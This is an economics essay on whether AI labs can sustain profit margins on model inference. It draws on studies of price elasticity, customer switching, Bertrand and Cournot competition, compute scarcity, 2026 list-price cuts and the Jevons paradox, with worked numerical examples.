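In the Azure records, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but a single model accounted for more than 90% of usage at most of those firms. Demirer and colleagues concluded that firms were mainly experimenting. The finding is limited evidence of loyalty to a lab, since firms on Azure were mostly choosing among OpenAI models.

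Kharazian reports that in Ramp's figures for October 2026, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both labs, which is at least half of those that paid for AI. A company that already has accounts with two labs can move work between them without signing a new contract.

The clearest recent cases of customers moving between labs involve coding products, and Altman relied on these when he spoke to Collison. Roytburg reports that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. SpaceXAI, whose Grok competes with Claude Code, went from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in October. In *Quick impressions*, the programmer Ghinda (2026) described a week of using OpenAI's Codex more than Claude. Moving the set-up was simple because Codex could automatically convert the instructions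 written for Claude. But when something urgent broke, Ghinda still opened Claude, which was familiar though not necessarily better. This is one person's experience over a week, but it suggests that agents can remove the technical work of switching without changing users' habits.

Large companies that have thoroughly tested a model in their own systems probably switch more slowly, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Labs may also try to make switching harder. But current evidence suggests that the switching condition holds fairly well for developers and coding tools.

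### How strongly buyers respond to price

Closed labs rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, so researchers have few price changes from which to learn. Demirer and colleagues got around this by studying open-weight models, because several companies host the same model and charge different prices for it. They compared the tokens that each host sold each day with the price it charged, using a regression of this form:

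log(tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and maximum text length + fixed effects

Here β is the price elasticity, and the fixed effects remove differences unrelated to price. With fixed effects for the date alone, the elasticity was −0.55, but better models both cost more and sell more, which hides some of the response to price. Comparing only hosts of the same model gave −1.08. The strictest version also controlled for each host's usual sales of each model and each model's total popularity on each day. It gave −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.1% more tokens.

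The standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between about −0.7 and −1.5. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether a price cut raises or lowers a host's revenue. Part of the response may also come from OpenRouter rather than customers, because OpenRouter can choose the host automatically, partly based on price.

The figure measures how one host's sales respond to its own price over a short period, not how much more AI the world would buy if every price fell. When a host cuts its price, some of the sales it gains come from other hosts and don't add to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market's short-run elasticity to be well below one, though they say it could be higher over several years as companies find more uses for cheap models.

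A price elasticity of −1.11 is surprisingly weak for a commodity. The hosts sell the same model on the same website, so one that undercuts its rivals should take most of their trade. Yet prices for a single open-weight model vary widely from host to host. Some of this variation reflects differences in service, since about one host in seven runs a model more than five times as fast as the slowest host. Many developers probably also choose a host once and do not check prices every day.

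Two other studies estimate the response for broader products, including closed models.

| Study | Whose price changes | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open-weight model | −1.11 |
| Lisk | One company's models in a price tier, such as its flagships | −0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One version of a model | about −0.7 |

The second row comes from a student paper, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026). The estimate depends on an assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption gives −1.10. Zhang and colleagues think their estimate is probably too close to zero, because expensive models may have advantages that their data don't capture. They also point out that a lab whose customers responded so weakly to price would gain by raising its prices.

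Buyers respond far more strongly to capability than to price. In Zhang and colleagues' main estimate, a model that is one standard deviation better, or roughly a year's progress in the models people use, has about fifteen times the market share at the same price. The developer of a model one standard deviation behind would have to cut its price to about a fiftieth to make up the difference. Even if buyers are as sensitive to price as the data plausibly allow, the price would have to fall to a thirteenth.

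### Why buyers pay more for the same score

Nagle and Yue looked at cases in which customers used a closed model although an open-weight one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. If all these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%, and buyers across the whole market would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025. That saving is real only if the open-weight models were as good in practice as on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue mention switching costs, brand and a reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons customers did not switch, but they cannot separate these with their data.

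Habit explains part of the premium. In April 2026, businesses in Ramp's data were still paying $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, although the much newer GPT-5.5 cost them $1.42. But habit cannot account for most of the premium, because the customers who pay it switch from one expensive model to another within months. Lisk found the same divide between open and closed products in how buyers react to price. When a product became more expensive, demand for others in its group rose about fifteen times as much as demand for products in the other group.

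Speed and reliability matter to many customers, but a customer who wants a fast open-weight model can choose a fast host. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but a company that does not want to send its data to China can use an American host or run the model on its own machines. Neither option helps a company that distrusts the model itself or expects its customers to distrust it. These concerns could keep a cautious bank away from open-weight models for years, though nobody has measured how many buyers share them.

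The most convincing explanation is that benchmarks miss much of what customers pay for. In Demirer and colleagues' data, scores alone account for only 10% of the variation in prices. Adding which company made the model explains another 13 percentage points, even after allowing for whether the model is open, how old it is and how much text it can take in. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi attributes this to brand, and lists uptime, support, privacy and fit with other tools among the things that benchmarks leave out. The cause could just as well be quality that benchmarks don't measure. If Anthropic's models were consistently better at long programming jobs than their scores suggest, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the company's identity.

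### Price per token and cost per task

A price per token also says little about what a piece of work costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) proposes a better measure:

cost per finished task = (tokens read × their price + tokens written × their price) × expected number of attempts

If each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. The invented example below compares two models on a programming task. The expensive model costs ten times as much per token, but uses half as many tokens and succeeds more often. A programmer spends two minutes checking each attempt, at a cost of $2.

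| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, read / written | $0.50 / $2 | $5 / $20 |
| Tokens per attempt, read / written | 400,000 / 50,000 | 200,000 / 25,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $0.30 | $1.50 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 90% |
| Expected attempts | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Token cost per finished task | $0.75 | $1.67 |
| Cost per finished task with checking | $5.75 | $3.89 |

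The tenfold difference in token price shrinks to a little over twofold per finished task, and the expensive model is cheaper overall once the programmer's time is included. The cheap model would cost more overall even if its tokens were free, because checking its attempts would still cost $5 per task. If the task were sorting emails, and both models got nearly all of them right with the same number of tokens and no checking, the full tenfold difference would remain.

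The example is designed to favour the expensive model, but on real tasks the cheaper one can be better value. Tunguz quotes results from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Harvey gave the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 extra training on legal work and tried it on 100 tasks. Kimi passed 15 for a total of $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14 for $954. That is $5.60 per passed task for Kimi and $68 for Opus. A difference of one task in a hundred is too small to show which model is better, and a lawyer would have to check the work of either, but the saving is large. The automation company Lindy moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's, and said it saved millions of dollars and got better results on many of its main uses.

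### Where the commodity description fits

The work a customer wants done matters more than the industry it belongs to. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 16 cents per million tokens read for legal uses, less than for translation, while Harvey's test tasks cost more than $9 each on Opus. The types of use on OpenRouter still differ in a regular way. For each type, the table gives Demirer and colleagues' average score for the models customers used in late 2025 and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how quickly a frontier version loses half its share.

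| Use | Average model score | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 | 9 weeks |
| Science | 0.47 | 15 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.37 | 37 weeks |
| Translation | 0.32 | no measurable decline |

Programmers switch models constantly, but they switch to better ones and pay for them, so their switching doesn't show that models are interchangeable. Translation passes a different part of the test, because its users need little capability and pay about 17 cents per million tokens. But they rarely look for other models, and translation is the most concentrated of the twelve uses. Once a model is good enough and costs almost nothing, users have little reason to look for another.

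A well-known open-weight model that many companies host is the closest thing to a true commodity. Simple, high-volume work on cheap models comes next, such as sorting messages or answering routine customer questions. Prices have fallen fastest in this part of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, and it finds no clear trend for flagships. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the ratio between the prices of OpenAI's most expensive and cheapest models rose from five to 25 in a single announcement.

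In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, the economist Alex Smolin predicts this kind of split, with customers who have low-value work moving to open-weight models and those with high-value work staying with premium ones. A lab's best response is then to lower its prices for the customers in between. Those customers are already giving up some capability to save money. Ramp reports that companies are making mid-priced models the default for their staff because these models are good enough for most work.

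Kharazian reports that expensive flagship models still made up 69.5% of businesses' spending on models in October 2026, slightly more than the month before, and that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. But the share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects much of that work to suit cheaper, faster models. If AI spreads mainly through such work, Altman's forecast of thin margins will fit more of the market than it does now.

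## How competition sets the margin

Even if customers can switch easily, how far prices fall depends on how the labs compete. Economists have two standard models of competition between a few firms, which give very different margins for the same customers and costs. In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and supplies everyone who wants to buy at it. In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the firms' combined output.

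### Price wars between identical products

Suppose two labs sell identical models, each spends $3 on inference per million tokens, and both charge $9. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand analyzed this kind of market in 1883.

1. One lab cuts its price to $8.90. Customers see no difference between the models, so they all move to the cheaper one. The lab gives up about 1% of its price and doubles its sales.
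2. The other lab now sells nothing, but it can win everyone back at $8.80.
3. The same temptation exists at every price above $3, so the cuts continue until both labs charge $3.
4. There they stop. A lower price would lose money on every token, and a higher one would lose every customer.

At a price of $3, the gross margin is zero, so nothing is left to pay for training. If each lab spent $10 billion training its model, each loses $10 billion. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the margin.

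In July 2026, Narayanan and Kapur argued in *Up the Stack* that inference meets the conditions for this result unusually well. At least three labs produce models that behave alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how close they are. The labs adopt the same methods at about the same time, so their costs are similar. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had a region to itself. Labs can change their prices at will, and cheaper models just behind the frontier would undermine any agreement to keep prices high. Routing tools let a customer easily send the same request to another supplier.

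This argument depends most on the claim that AI models are alike, which is also its least supported claim. Buyers pay a large premium for closed models, and even hosts of the same open-weight model charge different prices. In Bertrand's model, a host that charged a cent more than a competitor would have no customers. Narayanan and Kapur also acknowledge that Bertrand's model is a one-shot game, in which each firm sets its price once.

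The forecast is about a later stage of the industry, when ever larger training runs no longer keep producing better models, so an 85% gross margin at Anthropic in 2026 does not refute it. But nobody can properly test the forecast until progress slows.

*Unit economics vs. the singularity* makes a similar prediction but gives more weight to distillation, the training of a cheap model on the output of an expensive one. If progress slowed, distilled models would have time to catch up, and the price would fall to the cheapest producer's marginal cost. The essay adds that a frontier lab might be the cheapest producer and would then win the market but earn nothing. That last claim is too pessimistic, because a lab that can serve a million tokens for $2 when its nearest rival needs $3 can charge just under $3 and keep a gross margin of about a third.

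### A few firms that choose quantities

In Cournot's model, which dates from 1838, a firm knows that producing more will lower the price. Let P be the price, c the marginal cost, q one lab's output, Q the output of all labs together and ε the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. When a lab sells one more unit, it earns P − c on that unit. The extra supply also lowers the market price by about P ÷ (ε × Q), and the lab loses that amount on each of the q units it was already selling. It expands until the gain equals the loss:

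P − c = q × P ÷ (ε × Q)

Dividing both sides by P gives the margin:

(P − c) ÷ P = (q ÷ Q) ÷ ε

So a lab's margin is its market share divided by the elasticity. If n labs are the same size, each has a share of 1/n, and

margin = 1 ÷ (n × ε)

This is the gross margin if inference is the only marginal cost. At an elasticity of 1.1, the number of labs greatly affects the margin.

| Labs of equal size | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of inference cost |
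|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.43 |
| 6 | 15% | 1.18 |

The formula uses the elasticity of demand for the whole market, which Demirer and colleagues expect to be well below the 1.1 they measured for single hosts, at least in the short run. Three labs would each have a gross margin of 67% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17% at an elasticity of 2, which is closer to Altman's view that demand is almost unlimited. His belief that cheaper tokens will sell in enormous volume therefore supports his forecast of thin margins, at least if labs compete as the formula assumes.

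### Whether a few labs can keep moderate margins

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how labs would make a profit, and Amodei answered with Cournot's model. If about three firms each act independently and rationally, he said, margins do not fall to zero. He expects the industry to have three or perhaps four firms because a newcomer might need $100 billion and skills that few companies have. Its entry would also lower the margins that attracted it.

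Amodei's example was cloud computing, where three or four companies sell a product he called "very undifferentiated" and earn margins that are neither astronomical nor zero. He thinks models differ more than clouds do. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles, and each is better at some kinds of coding than at others.

High entry costs can explain why there are few labs, but not why those labs would avoid a price war, since two sellers are enough for Bertrand's result. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the cloud companies' margins to lock-in from services that work on only one cloud, fees for moving data out, and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. They contrast this with commercial aviation, which also needs a great deal of capital but typically earns net margins of 2–4%. If they are right, labs would need the clouds' switching costs as well as their small number to earn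 similar margins.

Differentiation is the stronger part of Amodei's case. A lab can charge more to the customers its model suits best, even if no model is best overall.

Patel replied that the quality of the alternative limits what any lab can charge. Suppose the leading lab and a rival both have costs of $3 per million tokens, the rival sells at cost, and customers think the leading model is worth $6 more. The leader can charge up to $9, a gross margin of 67%. If the rival closes two thirds of the quality gap, the most the leader can charge falls to $5 and its margin to 40%. If the rival catches up completely, the price falls to $3 and the margin to zero. On this view, the industry Amodei describes can never reach a steady state, because the labs earn money only while they keep making progress. Patel added that advances in AI methods seem to spread faster than almost any other technology.

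Amodei did not accept this, but he raised a related danger. If AI models learn to build other AI models, the ability to build them could spread throughout the economy. He thought this would turn everything, including AI, into a commodity at once, but that it was far off.

Frontier models quickly lose their share of revenue on OpenRouter, which supports Patel's view. A lab can replace each fading model with a better one, as Anthropic has done, but it then has to keep training new models to earn its margin.

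### What a 30% margin would pay for

By the break-even rule, a lab with a 30% gross margin covers its costs only if training takes no more than 30% of its compute and it has no expenses besides compute. If salaries and other expenses take 20% of revenue, training can take no more than 13% of compute.

Amodei's steady lab splits its compute spending equally between training and inference. With a 30% gross margin, such a lab would spend $70 on inference and $70 on training for every $100 of revenue, and lose $40. A higher training share would increase the loss, and Anthropic's was about 73% in the first half of 2026. Three labs of equal size might therefore have gross margins well above zero, as Amodei says, and all lose money.

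MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* also considers a 30% gross margin on inference, but it asks what would happen to Anthropic if richer rivals deliberately forced the margin down to that level to deprive it of money for training. Alphabet, Google's parent, is the obvious candidate, because its other businesses bring in cash and it makes more of its own technology, which lowers its costs. OpenAI has told investors that its inference margin will reach between 52% and 67% within five years, but MBI Deep Dives objects that no lab decides its gross margin alone.

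With an elasticity of 1.1, Cournot's formula gives three equal labs a margin of 30% each and two equal labs 45%. A lab would need 55% of the market to reach 50%. Three equal labs would each reach 50% if the elasticity were 0.67. They would earn Anthropic's 85% only if it were as low as 0.39, so the filing implies that demand is much less elastic than 1.1, that models are well differentiated, or that something else is holding prices up.

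Differentiation raises margins by making each lab's sales less sensitive to its own price. In general, a firm's margin is one divided by the elasticity of its own sales. For each of three equal labs selling the same product, that elasticity is three times the market elasticity of 1.1, or 3.3, which gives a margin of about 30%. If customers' preferences for particular models reduced the elasticity to 2, the margin would be 50%.

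A lab could also close the gap by cutting its training until a 30% margin was enough, but no lab can safely do this unless its rivals do too. All of them might do it if progress slowed, but slower progress would also shrink the leaders' advantage and so the margin they can get. Nobody knows whether that margin would fall faster than the margin they need.

### When no lab can serve everyone

Step 1 of Bertrand's price war assumes that the cheaper lab can serve all its rival's customers. In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed that if firms must build capacity before they compete on price, they end up with Cournot's result.

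In a hypothetical market, customers would use 12 trillion tokens a day if tokens were free, and one trillion fewer for each dollar added to the price per million. Two labs must buy their compute in advance, for $3 per million tokens. If each buys enough for 3 trillion tokens a day, they can sell all 6 trillion at $6 per million.

Neither lab can now gain by changing its price or adding capacity. A lab that cut its price to $5.90 would sell no more tokens, because its data centres are already full. A lab that raised its price to $7 would sell only 2 trillion tokens, and its revenue would fall from $18 million a day to $14 million. A lab that bought enough compute for 4 trillion tokens would push the price down to $5, and its profit would fall from $9 million a day to $8 million. So both labs keep a gross margin of 50%. If each had enough capacity for the whole market, the price war would start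 again, and the price could fall below $3, since the labs would already have paid for the compute.

The result depends on which customers get the cheaper firm's limited supply. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that competition can therefore be fiercer than in Cournot's model.

Labs fit the story fairly well because they order compute a year or more ahead. But their capacity is more flexible than a factory's. A lab can move chips from research to inference. If all of its compute were interchangeable, Anthropic could have served nearly four times as many tokens by stopping research. Better software also produces more tokens from the same hardware. In *AI Value Capture* (2026), Daniel Nishball, Dylan Patel and Cheang Kang Wen of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis report that three software improvements raised the output of one Nvidia chip from about 1,000 tokens a second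 to about 14,000.

### The argument from scarce compute

Nishball and colleagues nevertheless argued in May 2026 that rivals would not compete the labs' margins away. They reasoned that cheap open-weight models put little pressure on the price of the best closed ones, and that no frontier lab had enough compute to serve the whole market, so each could charge according to what its tokens were worth to customers. Anthropic was already turning business away by reserving Claude Code for subscriptions of at least $100 a month. They estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% in a few months.

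SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that a megawatt of computing capacity usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt used for inference. At those prices, the gross margin on that megawatt would be 70% to 80%.

A gap that wide attracts owners of compute. According to Dylan Patel, SpaceX was able to charge Anthropic and Google between $25 million and $40 million per megawatt of capacity because it had built its data centres first and could wait for a good offer. The table shows what a lab keeps if it earns $50 million per megawatt.

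| Yearly cost of a megawatt | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| $10m | 80% |
| $15m | 70% |
| $25m | 50% |
| $40m | 20% |

At $40 million a megawatt, a lab would be short of money for training even though customers still paid full price. Scarcity can keep token prices high while suppliers take much of the gain, as happened to Anthropic in the third quarter.

Scarcity also makes gross margins harder to interpret. Under Bertrand competition, price equals the cost of supplying one more unit, and when compute is short, that unit needs the most expensive compute on the market. If competition pushed revenue down to $40 million a megawatt, the highest price SpaceX obtained, a lab with older contracts at $13 million a megawatt would still have a gross margin of 68% on that capacity. Anthropic's high margin may therefore come partly from contracts it signed early, and that part will last only until those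 contracts expire.

Dylan Patel expected most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million a megawatt through 2027. Most builders need to sign up a customer before they can borrow, so they cannot hold out for a higher price as SpaceX did. He thought the labs' revenue could reach $70 million or $80 million a megawatt by then, but only if regulators let them release their best models. If a lab has to keep its best model back, customers compare its weaker models with those of its competitors.

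In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel predicts much higher margins for the best and most efficient model if compute becomes very expensive. He cites the Alchian–Allen effect: adding the same cost to a good product and a better one makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a task needs $1 of compute on either of two models, and the weaker model is sold at cost while the better one has a $2 markup. The better model costs three times as much. If the compute costs $10, the prices are $12 and $10, and few customers would choose the weaker model to save a sixth.

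Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient methods to end the scarcity. They point to American railways, which earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860 while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity eventually caught up, and many of the companies went bankrupt.

The supply of compute is growing quickly. Dylan Patel forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, and says that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. He still expects a shortage, because suppliers far up the supply chain respond slowly. Carl Zeiss, for example, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips, has raised its production plans only gradually. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such bottlenecks could last. By his estimate, $6 billion invested in chip factories adds a gigawatt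 of compute every year, and each gigawatt supports about $100 billion of annual revenue.

These views differ mainly in how far ahead they look. A shortage that lasted until 2029 would prove Dylan Patel right without contradicting Narayanan and Kapur. But Altman proposed a low margin "forever", and over that period the argument that scarcity will end is stronger, because supply would have to catch up with demand only once. Labs that had committed to years of expensive compute would then have trouble undercutting competitors.

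### List prices in 2026

Labs' published prices give an early test. The table shows the prices per million tokens read and written when each line or generation of models appeared, and after the latest cut. The figures come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Forlini (2026), *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, and Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

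List prices can be misleading for coding agents, because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step and labs charge much less for cached text. The last two columns therefore show an estimated average price for such work, assuming the agent reads 300 tokens for each one it writes and 90% of the reading comes from the cache. This is close to what Nishball and colleagues saw in their own use.

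| Models | First price | Latest price | Average price in agent work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | $10 / $50 (June) | $8 / $40 (November) | $2.06 to $1.11 | −46% |
| GPT-6 Astra to 6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 (September) | $8 / $40 (November) | $2.06 to $1.29 | −37% |
| Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 | $5 / $25 (July) | $4 / $20 (September) | $1.03 to $0.64 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.1 Sol | $5 / $30 (June) | $2 / $10 (September) | $1.05 to $0.32 | −69% |
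| GPT-5.6 Luna to 6 Luna | $1 / $6 (June) | $0.10 / $0.50 (September) | $0.21 to $0.02 | −90% |

OpenAI has priced its cheapest model, Luna, much as Bertrand would expect. Woolf notes that without the 80% price cut in July, Luna would have lost to the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality and cost. Luna now costs about as much as DeepSeek's smaller open-weight model, V4 Flash, which went on sale in April at $0.14 for reading and $0.28 for writing. Other labs also held down prices for their cheaper models in August, when Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price and Anthropic cancelled a planned increase (每日经济新闻, *多家美国人工智能公司密集宣布降价*, 2026).

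At the top of the market, the labs have undercut each other by less. On 9 November Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% below GPT-6 Astra, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable. Matching a price this quickly can discourage further cuts, even though the exchange looks like the start of a price war. A lab that expects its rival to match a cut within eight days gains only eight days of extra sales, and its price stays lower for good. Bertrand's model leaves out this calculation because its firms set prices only once.

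In the middle tier, Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so nobody would buy it if customers thought the two were the same. Forlini suggests that Opus could still be the better deal if it produces good results more often. But lower prices have helped OpenAI's Codex gain on Claude Code.

The SemiAnalysis argument has been more accurate about margins than about prices. Nishball and colleagues expected Anthropic to raise its margins further by selling more expensive models such as Mythos, which was announced at $25 for reading and $125 for writing. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost $8 and $40, 68% less. Yet Anthropic's reported gross margin for the first half of the year was even higher than they had estimated.

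Margins can rise while prices fall because the cost of producing a token has also been falling. Nishball and colleagues calculate that the best-optimised new Nvidia systems produce about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100 and cost about 70% more, which makes each token roughly a tenth as expensive. Anthropic attributed the price of Opus 5.5 to lower compute needs. In Cournot's model, halving the cost halves the price and leaves the margin unchanged, so falling prices alone do not show that the labs are heading for Bertrand's result.

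Anthropic's 85% gross margin covers January to June, before nearly all of these price cuts. If the average price its customers pay eventually fell by 40%, in line with its list prices, and the cost of a token stayed the same, its gross margin would be 75%. That is slightly more than the 73% it would need to cover its compute, before paying any salaries, if it kept using the same share of that compute for research.

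## Whether volume can replace margin

A lab whose prices keep falling can still do well if it sells enough. Altman told Collison that demand for intelligence rises "more than linearly" as its price drops. If so, lower prices would raise revenue, but not necessarily profit.

### Halving the price

Suppose a lab sells one unit of work for $1 and spends $0.30 on the inference, a gross profit of $0.70. If it halves the price, it keeps only $0.20 per unit, so it must sell 3.5 times as many units to earn the same amount. With a constant price elasticity ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, so

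gross profit = ($0.50 − $0.30) × 2^ε

| Elasticity | Units sold | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | $0.71 | $0.28 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | $1.07 | $0.43 |
| 1.8 | 3.48 | $1.74 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 4.00 | $2.00 | $0.80 |

At an elasticity of 1.1, about what Demirer and colleagues measured for single hosts of open-weight models, revenue rises by 7% and gross profit falls by 39%. The lab needs an elasticity of about 1.8 to keep its gross profit unchanged. Altman's "more than linearly" claim requires only an elasticity above one.

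A small price cut raises gross profit only if the elasticity exceeds one divided by the gross margin. That threshold is 1.4 at the original price, where the gross margin is 70%, and 2.5 after the price has halved and the margin is 40%. A lab with a gross margin of 5% would need an elasticity of 20 to gain from cutting further. Each cut makes the next one harder to justify. Even with an elasticity of 2, the lab in the example would earn the most at a price of $0.60, with a gross margin of 50%.

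A lab that cuts its price before its rivals do can also win customers from them, but only until they match the cut. After that, its gain in volume depends on the market's price elasticity of demand, which is probably below one in the short run.

### When costs fall too

The example is pessimistic because it assumes that the cost of inference stays constant. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

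Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24-fold fall on one mathematics test and a threefold fall on another.

These figures are prices, and a lab's costs may fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that labs briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it, so part of the early drop would be lost margin. The table assumes that cost falls as fast as the Epoch AI price estimate, which favours Altman's case. It again starts from a price of $1, a cost of $0.30 and a gross profit of $0.70.

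| Change | Gross profit at elasticity 0.5 | At 1.1 | At 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price halves, cost stays the same | $0.28 | $0.43 | $0.80 | 1.8 |
| Price and cost both halve (about a quarter's progress) | $0.49 | $0.75 | $1.40 | 1.0 |
| Price and cost both fall 13-fold (a year's progress) | $0.19 | $0.90 | $9.10 | 1.0 |
| Price halves, cost falls 13-fold | $0.67 | $1.02 | $1.91 | 0.55 |

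When price and unit cost fall by the same proportion, the gross margin stays at 70%, and gross profit rises if the price elasticity of demand is above one. This is the most favourable version of the volume argument, but it assumes that the lab keeps a high gross margin while its prices fall sharply.

In the last row, gross profit grows at almost any plausible elasticity, but most of the gain comes from cheaper inference. If the lab had kept its price at $1 after its costs fell, it would have earned $0.98, so cutting the price raises gross profit only if the elasticity is above 1.03. Rivals with the same lower costs might force the lab to cut its price anyway.

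### The Jevons paradox and long-run demand

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper power made engines worth using in many more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Narayanan and Kapur, who otherwise expect thin margins, accept that token use could similarly grow enough to more than make up for falling prices.

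The paradox has an exact condition. If better technology makes work k times cheaper by using one k-th of the resource, customers buy k^ε times as much work, and

use of the resource = k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)

When efficiency improves, total use of compute grows only if the elasticity of demand is above one. At an elasticity of 2, a 13-fold gain in efficiency would lead customers to buy 169 times as much work, which would take 13 times as much compute. Chip sales are not growing nearly that fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand were that elastic, compute would run short and prices would stop falling.

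In AI, compute plays the role that coal plays in the Jevons paradox, so the paradox most clearly benefits companies that sell chips and data centre space. A lab benefits only if it keeps a margin on the extra usage.

The elasticity of demand cannot be inferred from labs' sales, because models improve as they get cheaper. Lower prices and discounts cut Anthropic's average price by about 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while usage valued at the old prices grew by about 52%. Cheaper tokens could explain all of that growth only if the elasticity were about 12. If the price of a given quality of work fell by 47%, in line with the Epoch AI estimate, an elasticity of 1.6 would be enough. Even 1.6 is too high if some of the growth came from companies that had only just learned what the models could do.

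Short-run estimates may well understate how much demand will respond to lower prices over several years. When petrol becomes cheaper, people drive a little more at first, and only later buy bigger cars or move further from work. Similarly, when token prices fall suddenly, a company has to redesign its procedures, connect its data and build software before it can use many more tokens. Some of the largest uses may be products that nobody would have thought to build at the old price.

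But tokens are only part of what AI work costs. In the earlier programming example, the expensive model used $1.67 of tokens per finished task, and having a programmer check the work cost another $2.22. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 2 with respect to this total cost. Halving the token price then lowers the total by 21%, and customers buy about 62% more, so the elasticity with respect to the token price is only 0.7. Even if tokens were free, demand would only triple. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article calls the cost of checking "the price of trust" and predicts that it will fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a benchmark score.

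Demand could still be "effectively uncapped", as Altman says, if agents learn to check work reliably, because checking would then get cheaper along with everything else. Until they do, demand should respond less to token price cuts as tokens become a smaller share of the total cost.

### Spreading the cost of training

Altman's plan to pay for training with a modest profit on enormous sales resembles average-cost pricing, in which a company charges just enough to cover all its costs:

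price = marginal cost + fixed cost ÷ quantity

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on training and $0.30 per million tokens on inference, and has no other costs. The last column shows how elastic demand would have to be for the lower price alone to raise sales from the level in the first row.

| Tokens sold a year | Training cost per million | Price per million | Gross margin | Elasticity needed |
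|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quadrillion | $1.00 | $1.30 | 77% | |
| 50 quadrillion | $0.20 | $0.50 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 100 quadrillion | $0.10 | $0.40 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | $0.01 | $0.31 | 3% | 3.2 |

The lab breaks even in every row, so in principle even a 3% gross margin can pay for training if volume is high enough. But the price can't go below $0.30, so past a certain point the lab has to find many more customers without offering them a much better price. Most of that growth would have to come from better models or new uses.

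The training bill would also have to stay at $10 billion while sales grew a hundredfold. If the bill grew as fast as sales, the lab would need a gross margin of 77% at any size. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and goes mostly to research, so the company is not yet close to spreading a fixed cost over growing sales.

A lab also has to set its price before it knows its volume. If it charges $0.40 per million tokens in the hope of selling 100 quadrillion tokens but sells only 50 quadrillion, it takes in $20 billion, spends $15 billion on inference and $10 billion on training, and loses $5 billion. Raising the price to $0.50 would cover these costs only if sales did not fall.

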